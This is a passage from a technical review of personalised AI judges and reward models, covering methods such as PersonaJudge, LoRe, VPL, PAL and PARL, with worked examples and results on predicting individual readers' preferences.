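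The design of the prompts may explain part of this result. Half of the examples in the first prompt are neutral whenever possible, so they don't show how often the annotator normally answers "neutral". The simple predictor relies on this kind of information. Annotators answered "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, but the judges did so only 10% to 20% of the time. PersonaJudge identified 36% of the real neutral answers on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness. Stating in the prompt how often the annotator usually gives each answer would be an easy improvement to test.

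Three annotators judged each pair, so He and colleagues could also test PersonaJudge on answers that differed from the majority's. These made up 20% of answers on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness, and PersonaJudge predicted 37% and 36% of them correctly. A judge that always predicts the majority's answer would get none of them right, but random guessing would get 33%, so this result alone is weak evidence of personalisation.

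They report two further signs that the judge was not guessing. It disagreed with the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did too. When both disagreed with the majority, it gave the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two remaining answers. The test with other people's examples is better evidence, because annotators may disagree with the majority most often on ambiguous pairs, where a judge's answers would also vary even if it knew nothing about the annotators.

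*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four prompted judges could predict which parts of personalised research reports real users had liked. Each judge had six examples and the same background material as the users, but none did better than always giving the more common answer.

### Evidence from reviews

The PersonaJudge and P-GenRM results concern chatbot replies and may not carry over to stories. The closest evidence comes from *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, in which Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave eight off-the-shelf models five of a reviewer's past ratings and asked them to predict the next. They used Wang and colleagues' film plots, Amazon book descriptions and recipes.

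Adding a reviewer's written reviews to prompts that already contained their past scores raised the correlation between predicted and real ratings for every model on every dataset. The largest gain the paper highlights was o3's on film plots, where the Spearman correlation rose by 0.147. Both kinds of prompt showed how harshly the reviewer scored, so severity alone can't explain the gain. But on books and recipes, where most ratings were close to the maximum, the models still did worse than the reviewer-average baseline.

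Ryu and Yanaka also tested general descriptions of taste, such as "I like action movies". Their data contained no such descriptions, so they had a model write them from the reviews. The descriptions alone predicted ratings much less accurately than the reviews and scores did. Similarly, in the SynthesizeMe results, examples helped the larger model more than a persona did. But a description written by the reviewer might contain other information.

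Asking the model to write the review it expected from the reviewer, and then the score, improved the correlation in 15 of 24 cases and helped small models most clearly. Adding "Let's think step by step" to this prompt made results worse in five of six cases. The model then tended to list likes and dislikes together and give a middling score.

### Choosing examples and collecting reasons

Four to eight past judgements are a sensible starting point, and more may help if they cover different subjects. Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice from a user, up to 15, the most they tested. Accuracy did not rise in the same way on PRISM, where many of a user's choices come from the same few conversations.

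When a reviewer has a longer history, the developer can select the past texts most similar to the new one. Ryu and Yanaka found that models predicted film ratings better when the past films were similar to the new one. Reviews also helped when the past films were different, so a short or mixed history is still worth using.

Reasons take a long time to collect. In PersonaJudge, a judgement took about 57 seconds, and explaining it took about another five minutes. Eight judgements with reasons therefore take about 45 minutes, enough time for nearly 50 judgements without them. He and colleagues tested no more than eight examples, so their results don't show whether eight judgements with reasons would work better than nearly 50 without.

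Giving the model reasons as well as judgements added 3.5 points on helpfulness and 1.6 on harmlessness, but only the helpfulness gain was significant. For most projects, it makes sense to collect reasons for about four judgements per reader and compare the results with and without them. A typed sentence or two might be enough, since ordinary written reviews helped with films. Readers who have already published reviews don't need to write new reasons.

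### When the judge should abstain

A judge can also abstain, giving no verdict when its confidence is low. The developer can then ask the reader or fall back on a consensus judge. Abstaining differs from predicting "neutral", which is a verdict that the reader has no preference.

A model's stated certainty is not by itself a reliable guide to whether it is right. In Dong and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-3.5 gave a certainty of at least 80 for 97% of the survey questions and was right on 57% of them. GPT-4's certainty was more informative, but it was rarely confident outside the Reddit task. Fine-tuning may help, as Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained models' probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies of people's answers.

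Setting the threshold with human labels is safer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for judges of factual correctness. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, then uses labelled examples to find a certainty threshold that, with high probability, keeps errors among the judgements above it within that rate. If the judge's certainty is too low, it searches the web for more information, and it abstains only if its certainty is still too low. Instead of searching the web, a personalised judge could look up more of the reader's past reviews.

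Testing a confidence threshold takes many labels. Suppose the maximum allowed error rate is 20% and the judge makes 30 errors in 200 confident verdicts, or 15%. If its true error rate were 20%, it would make 30 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so the threshold passes at 95% confidence. Six errors in 40 verdicts is also 15%, but a judge with a true error rate of 20% would make six or fewer errors more than a quarter of the time, so the threshold fails. Few readers will supply 200 labels, so the developer usually has to pool labels across readers. The limit then holds on average, but the judge may still be wrong much more often for a reader with unusual tastes.

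The choice of confidence measure also affects how reliably a judge reaches a target rate of agreement with people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator and tested it on four datasets. When the target was 85%, judges using this estimator met it more reliably than judges using simpler measures, such as the model's own probability for its verdict.

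Choosing among many drafts is harder than comparing two. In simulations for *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the LLM judge's confidence predicted human agreement less well as the number of candidates grew. The method therefore narrows the candidates first, then picks one only if confidence is high enough.

Abstaining can also remove the cases that need personalisation most. Given only a person's religion, GPT-4 was still confident about 92 of the PRISM pairs and right on 88% of them, presumably because one answer was better for almost anyone. A judge that gives verdicts only on such pairs will look accurate, but a consensus judge would give much the same verdicts. To detect this, a developer can run a consensus judge on the same confident cases, measure how often the two judges disagree, and check which one the reader agrees with when they do.

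## Learning reward functions with parameters for each person or group

A prompted judge has to process a reader's profile again for every new text. Another kind of judge stores each reader's preferences as a short list of numbers. The developer first uses many readers' choices between texts to learn which qualities they value differently, then uses a few choices from a new reader to estimate how much each quality matters to that person.

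### Shared functions and personal weights

A pooled reward model gives each text one score, r(x). A low-rank reward model gives it several, V_1(x) to V_B(x), which are the same for every reader. It then combines them using weights that belong to reader u:

r_u(x) = w_u · V(x) = w_u1 V_1(x) + … + w_uB V_B(x)

The Bradley–Terry model turns these personal rewards into a prediction as before:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · [V(A) − V(B)])

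Low-rank reward models are so called because a table of every reader's reward for every text has a rank of at most B, however many readers and texts there are. Matrix factorisation has the same form but needs other people's ratings of each text, whereas a low-rank reward model computes V(x) from the text itself. It does this only once per text, so scoring a draft for a thousand readers takes little more computation than scoring it for one.

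Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit the shared functions and the weights together. An existing reward model turns each text into 4,096 numbers and stays fixed. Each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers try between 2 and 50 functions and keep the number that works best on held-out choices. Training minimises:

loss = Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −ln σ(w_u · [V(chosen) − V(rejected)])

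The inner sum covers the n_u choices that reader u made. Dividing by n_u stops someone with a hundred choices from counting more than someone with four. Every training step adjusts both the functions and the weights. If the readers who pick the tenser story in one pair tend to do so in other pairs, the loss falls when one function tracks suspense and has a high weight for those readers, so the model can learn this preference without anyone labelling stories as suspenseful.

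LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so representing a reader who dislikes suspense requires another function that rewards calm stories. For a new reader, the program keeps V fixed and adjusts only that reader's weights to minimise the same loss.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* instead looks for shared structure in the parameters of the personal reward models, so it does not need to assume that everyone's rewards come from the same few functions.

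### A new reader and three choices

Suppose two shared functions happen to measure suspense and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A new reader starts with a weight of 0.5 on each and makes three choices. The last two columns show the probability the model gives to the reader's actual choice.

| Choice | Chosen story (suspense, warmth) | Rejected story | Difference | With equal weights | After fitting |
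|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | +2, −1 | 62% | 80% |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | −1, +2 | 62% | 40% |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | +1, −2 | 38% | 60% |

The weights add up to 1, so the program only has to find the suspense weight, a. Each choice pushes a up or down by (1 − P) × (suspense difference − warmth difference), where P is the probability in the table. With equal weights, the three pushes are 0.38 × 3 = 1.13, 0.38 × (−3) = −1.13 and 0.62 × 3 = 1.87. The first two cancel, leaving 1.87. With a step size of 0.1, a rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Further steps bring it to 0.80, where the pushes add up to zero, so the fitted weights are 0.80 for suspense and 0.20 for warmth.

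In a fourth pair, Story A scores 4 for suspense and 1 for warmth, and Story B scores 2 and 4. The difference in reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, so the predicted chance that the reader prefers A is σ(1.0), or 73%. With equal weights of 0.5, the chance would be 38%.

However, three choices are very little evidence. If the reader had made the opposite choice in the third pair, the suspense weight would be 0.31 and the chance of preferring A would be only 19%. A developer can reduce such swings by penalising weights that are far from the average reader's.

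The pairs also need to involve a trade-off. If one story beats the other by two points on both suspense and warmth, the model predicts an 88% chance that any reader will choose it, whatever their weights, so we would learn nothing about a new reader's weights by asking about that pair.

### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on readers whose choices had played no part in learning the shared functions:

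| Data | Choices per new reader | Pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users with similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users give LoRe an advantage because the researchers built each user's preferences as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, the form LoRe assumes. On the Reddit choices, which came from 40 real annotators, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each training user supplied 150 choices instead of 100, mostly because the pooled model improved. Part of LoRe's lead may therefore have arisen because the pooled model had too little training data.

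The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four choices per person. P-GenRM, the fine-tuned judge that generates its own criteria, gained only two points over a pooled model on a filtered version of the same data.

### A hidden variable inferred from choices

LoRe has to fit new weights for each new reader. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid this with a second network, called an encoder. The encoder takes a set of one person's choices and produces a probability distribution over z, a hidden list of numbers that represents the person's taste. The reward function then takes both the text and z as inputs. For each choice, the method, VPL, minimises:

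loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution, q. The second term measures how far q is from a fixed starting distribution, p, and discourages q from being narrower than the choices justify.

A wide distribution means the encoder has not yet identified what the person likes, and a developer can use the distribution's width to choose the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose questions this way and reached the same performance with half as many.

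The main test of VPL on text used simulated people. The researchers took an existing set of chatbot answers scored for several qualities, and created one user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed. With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL reached 74.75% accuracy and the pooled reward model 49.84%. The pooled model could not have done better than about 50%, because the two users chose opposite answers in every pair. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.49% and the pooled model's rose to 53.48%.

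VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder. This is encouraging because real people are inconsistent too. But VPL only had to recognise which of two known types a user belonged to, which is much easier than describing a stranger's taste. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge they relied on synthetic users because large datasets of realistic, diverse preferences did not exist.

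### Prototype tastes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent a reader's taste as a point. Their model places texts in a space where nearby texts are ones that people find similar. Each reader has an ideal point, a_u, and likes a text more the closer it is to that point:

r_u(x) = −‖f(x) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K

The points p_1 to p_K are prototype tastes that all readers share. The function f places texts and ideal points in the space. As in LoRe, a reader's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each reader's taste is a mixture of the prototypes.

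Scoring a text by its distance from a reader's ideal can capture a preference for a moderate amount of some quality. A reader whose ideal suspense level is 3 will rank a story at 3 above stories at 1 and 5. A fixed weight on suspense can't reproduce this, because it ranks either the most or the least suspenseful story first. In a second version of PAL, the ideal also depends on the prompt, so the same person can want a tense thriller and a gentle bedtime story. Bose and colleagues point out that this second version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

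PAL works well when researchers build strong differences in taste into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to images and simulated two groups of users who preferred different filters. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that used one set of preferences for everyone. The published version, *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports 91.6% accuracy for new users on Reddit summaries after ten choices each, compared with about 55% for the best rival. In that test, however, most users preferred longer summaries and the rest shorter ones, so PAL only had to identify which group a user belonged to.

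Extra prototypes barely improved the 2024 version's accuracy on annotators' real choices between Reddit summaries. It scored 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. The researchers attribute this to how such data is collected. When annotators must follow a strict rubric, and only those who agree with the project's organisers are kept, their choices reflect the rubric more than their own tastes. Anyone collecting data for a personalised judge should therefore ask readers which text they prefer, without telling them what makes a text good.

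### Predicting a group's preferences from a few examples

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) predict how a group's answers divide among several options. Their method, GPO, adds a small network to an unchanged language model. The network receives some texts and the group's preference scores for them, then predicts the group's scores for other texts.

In each round of training, the program picks a group, splits its data at random into examples and test items, and adjusts the network to predict the test items. Repeating this across many groups teaches the network to infer preferences from examples, which it can then do for a new group without further training. The order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction.

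Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys covering 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, giving it 15 or 20 examples for each new group. GPO predicted the distributions of answers more accurately than the best alternative, a language model fine-tuned to use the same kind of examples. Its alignment score, which measures how close the predicted distributions are to the real ones, was 7.1% higher for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. GPO was also the best at predicting individuals' answers across 15 survey topics.

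All of these were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers leave longer texts and individual creative preferences to future work. Fifteen examples may reveal much less about a group's taste in fiction, because two stories can differ in many ways, while a survey question has only a few fixed answers.

### Separating taste from the occasion

The other methods treat every choice as evidence of a lasting taste, even though someone may prefer a short answer because they are in a hurry, or a gentle story because they have had a bad day. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting tastes from these temporary circumstances.

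Their model turns each past choice into a vector and replaces it with the closest entry in a shared "codebook", a learned set of vectors that each represent a recurring trait. A choice about work and one about shopping can map to the same entry if both reflect a preference for directness. The user's entries and the current conversation then go into one of two models. One writes a description of what the user probably wants now, for a general language-model judge to use, and the other scores answers directly.

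With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these descriptions raised accuracy on PRISM from 56.3% to 59.4%, compared with 57.5% for the best competing description. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1%, but the margins of error there are about four points. When the current conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, the method's accuracy was only about 4 points lower than on similar conversations, while that of two rival methods, one of them SynthesizeMe, fell by 14 to 18 points.

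### Conflicting results on PRISM

Zhang and colleagues also retrained several earlier methods on PRISM, which makes it possible to compare their results with LoRe's. These are accuracies for people who were not in the training data:

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 3B model | Zhang and colleagues, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
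| VPL | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 59.0% | – | – |
| GPO | – | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| EpiPersona | – | 60.2% | 58.5% |

LoRe scored ten points above the pooled model in Bose and colleagues' tests, but three to five points below it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The starting model may be the main reason. Bose and colleagues built LoRe on a reward model that had already learned from many human choices, while Zhang and colleagues started from general Llama models. LoRe's simple functions can use only the information in the starting model's numbers. The two teams also selected users and conversations differently.

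With the larger model, EpiPersona leads VPL by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.8. Its pooled baseline may also be weak, since Ryan and colleagues' pooled reward models did better on a filtered version of PRISM.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence for personalised reward models as mixed and cites a study in which models without personalisation often did as well or better. Personal weights are therefore worth using only if they beat a pooled model, trained from the same starting model on the same choices, when both are tested on new readers.

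### Finding groups and averaging their tastes

A group can have its own weights, w_g, in the same formula. The simplest approach is to set the groups in advance by country, age or another label, as Zhao and colleagues did, and fit one set of weights to each group's choices. These weights can predict the preferences of a new member who has made no choices, but their accuracy depends on how well the label predicts taste.

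A model can also learn the groups from people's choices. Fitting weights for each reader and then clustering them is unreliable with only four choices per reader, because the weights are mostly noise. PAL avoids this problem by learning its prototypes from everyone's choices at once. On simulated users with two to six interests, its accuracy reached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests. However, each user had answered up to a thousand questions, and real readers don't fall into a known number of types.

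Once a group exists, its members may still disagree, and someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. In a low-rank model, averaging the members' weights gives the same result as averaging their rewards. Here are three invented readers' scores for four drafts:

| Reader | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
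| Average | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Draft B has the highest average, although two of the three readers prefer Draft A. Cleo's strong dislike of Draft A outweighs Ana's and Ben's slight preference for it. For a reading group, that may be the right result, because everyone enjoys Draft B. But averaging the scores assumes that a point means the same to each reader.

Rewards learned from choices don't justify that assumption. A reader who chooses very consistently can end up with larger rewards, and so more influence on the average, than one who sometimes chooses at random. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of VPL's rewards varied greatly between users. To address this, they replaced each reward with a probability, between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that option to others in the data, as predicted by the model.

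Training a single reward model on everyone's choices also combines preferences, though less visibly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that a model trained this way ranks options in the same way as a Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Draft A gets 3 points each from Ana and Ben and none from Cleo, for a total of 6. Draft B gets 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 7, and wins again. This result depends on Drafts C and D, even though no reader ranks either of them first. Without them, Draft A would beat Draft B by 2 points to 1.

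### Panels of simulated readers

Jury learning combines individual judgements explicitly. The developer decides who sits on a panel, a model predicts each member's verdict, and a voting rule combines the predictions. For example, a magazine could reserve a third of the seats for subscribers under 30, even if they supplied only a tenth of the training data.

Freedman's adaptive pluralistic alignment builds such a panel from low-rank reward models:

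1. The program learns shared functions and a set of weights for each person, as in LoRe, but allows negative weights.
2. A language model writes several candidate answers. Each simulated juror ranks them using that person's reward function, and a vote picks the winner.
3. When values may have changed, the developer asks new participants a small selection of the original questions. The program fits weights for them, keeps the shared functions fixed and adds them to the pool of possible jurors.

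Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Draft A would win in the example because two of the three readers rank it first. Adding a near-copy of a draft doesn't substantially change the result, since the copy's votes pass to the original when the copy is eliminated. This helps when judging generated drafts, which are often similar. Under a plain count of first choices, two versions of Draft A could split Ana's and Ben's votes and leave a three-way tie with Draft B.

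Freedman tested the system on simulated people with 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century moral values. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the winner. The developer therefore has to defend both choices, but other people can at least inspect them, whereas in pooled training they are hidden.

The accuracy of a simulated vote also depends on how well the judge predicts each juror's preference. If those predictions are 60% accurate, adding jurors cancels independent errors but not errors that the shared functions cause for every juror. Similarly, refitting the weights can't capture a new taste that the old functions don't cover.

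### How varied the readers must be

Suppose every reader in the training data gives suspense and warmth equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two. The program can predict these readers well without learning to tell suspense from warmth, but it would fail on a new reader who cares only about suspense.

Kang works out how much variety is needed. Let g(x) be the learned values of the shared functions for text x minus their true values. This error changes the reward for reader u by w_u · g(x). Kang measures the resulting error in the reward as the average of (w_u · g(x))² over readers and texts.

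If the program overrates a story's suspense by one point and underrates its warmth by one, then g = (1, −1). For readers who give suspense and warmth weights of 0.5 each, the change in reward is zero, and no number of choices will reveal the error. If half the readers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other half have 0.2 and 0.8, the reward changes by 0.6 for the first half and −0.6 for the second. The measure is then 0.6² = 0.36, and the readers' choices will reveal the error.

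The condition requires this average to stay above zero for every wrong set of functions that would change some reader's best text, even when the weights are almost exactly right. This means readers' weights must differ in every direction that affects a recommendation, but they need not differ in others.

Kang proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. The proof measures learning by regret, the total reward that users lose when the system recommends something other than their best option. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has regret that never exceeds a fixed limit. If it fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. That logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the failure would not be disastrous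 for existing users.

The proof assumes a finite set of users, rewards that are exactly weighted sums of shared functions, and a best option that always beats the second-best by some minimum margin. Two good drafts of a story may well differ by less than that. The theorem also doesn't give the number of readers a developer needs. It does suggest recruiting readers with different tastes, since they can reveal distinctions that even a much larger group of fans of one genre can't.

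### Minorities and unreadable weights

A model with only a few shared reward functions can predict some readers' preferences poorly, even when it is trained on a varied group. Training lowers the loss most by capturing differences that affect many people. If one reader in fifty loves experimental prose, a function for that taste lowers the total loss very little, so training may use the function for a more common taste instead. The model then approximates those few readers' preferences with the closest available mixture of other people's tastes.

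Average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority of readers. A judge that is right 75% of the time for nine-tenths of readers and 35% of the time for the rest has an average accuracy of 71%, yet that last tenth would do better with the opposite of its recommendations. Developers should therefore report how accuracy varies across readers, pooling those with similar tastes when there are too few test choices per reader. Giving under-represented readers more weight in training can help. Adding reward functions can too, but each one adds a weight that must be estimated from every new reader's few choices.

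The weights are hard to interpret because learned functions have no names, unlike suspense and warmth in the worked example, and different functions can produce the same predictions. For example, 0.8 × suspense + 0.2 × warmth equals 0.6 × suspense + 0.2 × (suspense + warmth). A program that had learned suspense and (suspense + warmth) as its two functions would therefore store the same reader as 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. LoRe's rule that weights add up to 1 excludes some of these alternatives but doesn't give the functions a meaning.

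A developer can look at the texts that a function scores highest and guess what it measures, but the guess may be wrong. A reader who disagrees with a verdict is worse off, because they can't tell from a list of weights what the judge got wrong, and can correct it only by making more choices.

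## Learning a written checklist for each person

A personal rubric puts a reader's preferences into words, so the reader can see which criteria the judge applies and correct them. If one criterion is "the characters are willing to challenge authority" and the reader doesn't care about that, they can delete it. Each criterion is a separate yes-or-no question, so a developer can see which one lowered a story's score and whether that criterion agrees with the reader's ratings. An inferred persona is readable too, but the judge has to work out how a general description applies to a particular story. Personal criteria can also help build test data, as in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where a model writes one answer that meets a user's criteria and another that avoids them.

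### Whether corrections help

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) measured how much people's corrections improve a judge. A language model suggested reasons for choosing one option over another, then condensed them into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. In one experiment, 449 people chose between films, and in the other, 450 people chose between responses to moral dilemmas. Each person made 20 choices, and a simple model estimated how much they valued each quality.

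After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied about their preferences. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its level, from "skip" to "love" in the film study. The table shows how much these corrections changed the model's accuracy on choices it had not been fitted to:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
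| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. But participants preferred the corrected profile in all four cases, including the one where it predicted their choices no better. A person's approval of a rubric is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, and developers should also test it on new choices.

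Readers may spot mistakes in a rubric more easily if they see it applied. Participants in the study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool for giving feedback on writing, found logical flaws in their own criteria when they applied them to actual texts.

### How PARL writes a rubric

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a language model with 8 billion parameters to write a rubric from texts that a user has written. Their method, PARL, has three steps:

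1. The model reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and proposes ten criteria. Each should cover a single feature and allow a clear yes or no.
2. A judge checks each criterion against those same texts and drops it if too few of them meet it. At the strictest setting, a criterion survives only if every text meets it.
3. The program takes another text by the user and collects imitations of it from five text generators. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write rubrics that score the real text above the imitations.

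To score a text, the judge estimates the probability that it meets each criterion. The score, S, is the average of these probabilities. The training reward depends on this margin:

margin = σ(κ[S(real) − S(imitation 1)]) × … × σ(κ[S(real) − S(imitation m)])

The program subtracts each imitation's score from the real text's score and multiplies the difference by κ, which is 20. It then applies σ, the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, to get a number between 0 and 1. The margin is the product of these numbers over all the imitations. An imitation contributes σ(2) = 0.88 if the real text scores 0.1 higher and 0.12 if it scores 0.1 lower, so one high-scoring imitation can make the margin small.

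The criteria below are shortened from a rubric that PARL wrote for an Amazon reviewer. The probabilities are invented:

| Criterion | Real review | Imitation 1 | Imitation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses casual language with contractions | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Uses loose, run-on sentences | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Judges films by entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
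| Score, S | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The real review leads by 0.10 and 0.02, so the margin is σ(2) × σ(0.4) = 0.88 × 0.60 = 0.53.

Without the criterion about entertainment value, the scores would be 0.925, 0.725 and 0.87, and the margin would rise to σ(4) × σ(1.1) = 0.74. Training would therefore favour the shorter rubric, even though it omits the only criterion that describes what this person values in a film. That criterion did not help to identify the real review because the imitations met it too.

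The reward has two versions. PARL-B uses 10 × C × margin, and PARL-A multiplies this by S(real), which favours criteria that the real text clearly meets. C is 1 if at least two criteria pass the filter, 0.5 if one does and 0 if none do, so an empty rubric gets a reward of 0.

### Results on reviews, posts and headlines

Qiu and colleagues tested PARL on Amazon reviews of books and films, Reddit posts and news headlines. A text passes if the judge considers it more likely than not to meet every criterion in the user's rubric. These are the pass rates with PARL-A's rubrics, which have four or five criteria on average:

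| Text | Amazon | Reddit | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the user | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Generator fine-tuned on users' texts | 87.7% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Generator prompted with the user's past texts | 32.5% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Generator with no information about the user | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The real text's lead over the best imitation is 0.026 on Amazon, 0.078 on Reddit and 0.018 on headlines. Qiu and colleagues report that all three leads are statistically significant, but the lead on headlines amounts to only about 15 of 819 headlines. The best imitation in each task came from a type of generator that PARL had trained against. In an appendix, seven other generators that were not used in its training did worse than the best generator. All the generators were small models, though, and a stronger one might close the gap.

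The next table compares PARL with other ways of writing the rubrics. Coverage is the share of users for whom at least one criterion survived the filter:

| Rubric writer | Lead, Amazon | Lead, Reddit | Lead, headlines | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.001 | −0.007 | −0.012 | 49–75% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.007 | 0.004 | −0.022 | 82–87% |
| PARL-0, trained without the margin | 0.000 | −0.031 | −0.001 | 100% |
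| PARL-A | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 99–100% |
| PARL-B | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 99–100% |

Training rewarded PARL-0 only for a high score on the real text, so it learned to write criteria that almost any text meets. On Amazon, every real review and almost every imitation passed. On Reddit, the best imitations passed more often than the users' own posts. The margin discourages such criteria because it is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, when five imitations all score the same as the real text.

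Qiu and colleagues also removed parts of PARL-A on the Amazon task. Without the consistency filter, the real text's lead over the best imitation fell from 0.026 to 0.011, and coverage fell to 90.5%. Without reinforcement learning, the lead was 0.001 and coverage was 49.1%. When the model saw none of the user's past texts, the best imitation beat the real text by 0.018. With two past texts, the real text still had no lead. It led by 0.002 with five and by 0.019 with eight. Rewarding the model for writing more criteria raised the average from 4.0 to 6.6 per user, but the best imitation then scored slightly higher than the real text.

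*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that untrained rubrics fail in a similar way. A language model read ten posts by each of 50 bloggers and listed five traits of their style as yes-or-no questions. Each blogger's other posts had 43% of the listed traits on average, barely more than the 39% for posts by other bloggers. Posts that a model generated from a written profile of the blogger's style had 54%. Sawant attributes this higher score to the similarity between the profile and the trait list. Both came from the same kind of analysis, so the generator followed instructions that closely resembled the test. The lists also changed between runs. When the model repeated the analysis for ten bloggers, two lists for the same person had an average overlap of 0.22, where 1 means identical.

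PARL addresses both faults by filtering out traits that the user's texts lack and by training against imitations. It clearly improves on asking a model for a list of traits, at least for recognising what a user wrote.

### Authorship and preference

PARL instructs the model to focus on how the user writes, but people's writing is a poor guide to what they like to read. ExPerT's references have the same limitation. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) also treats fidelity to an author's style as separate from alignment with a person's preferences. Someone who quickly writes reviews in run-on sentences may love polished novels, but the Amazon rubric above would give a novel credit for contractions and loose sentences.

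Qiu and colleagues never compare the rubrics' scores with users' ratings or choices of texts. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a study with people, so nobody asked the users whether their rubrics described them. The researchers acknowledge that only the user can define their own preferences, and they call the rubric a proxy.

The real text's lead is ambiguous even as evidence of authorship. Machines wrote all the alternatives, so a rubric could favour the real text simply because it sounds human. The pass rates suggest that sounding human matters. Giving a generator the user's past texts raised its pass rate by only 5 to 14 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on many users' writing, with the past texts still in the prompt, raised the rate by another 35 to 55 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the generator to use the past texts better, but it also made its writing more like human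 writing in general.

Sawant's results show how strong the signs of machine writing can be. A model trained to recognise authors gave posts by the same blogger an average similarity of 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. Generated posts averaged 0.48 to 0.51 against the bloggers they imitated, so they were less like their targets than other bloggers' posts were. These generators had not been fine-tuned, unlike PARL's strongest rivals. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also suggests that each model has a characteristic style, distinct from those of people and other models. Comparing the real text with other users' posts instead of generated ones would remove signs of machine writing as a cue.

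Like ExPerT, PARL is best suited to judging text written on a user's behalf. But people may disagree with a measure of authorship about whether a text matches their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI-written drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. The edited texts remained closer in style to AI-written text than to the participants' unaided writing, yet participants often felt that the texts represented their style.

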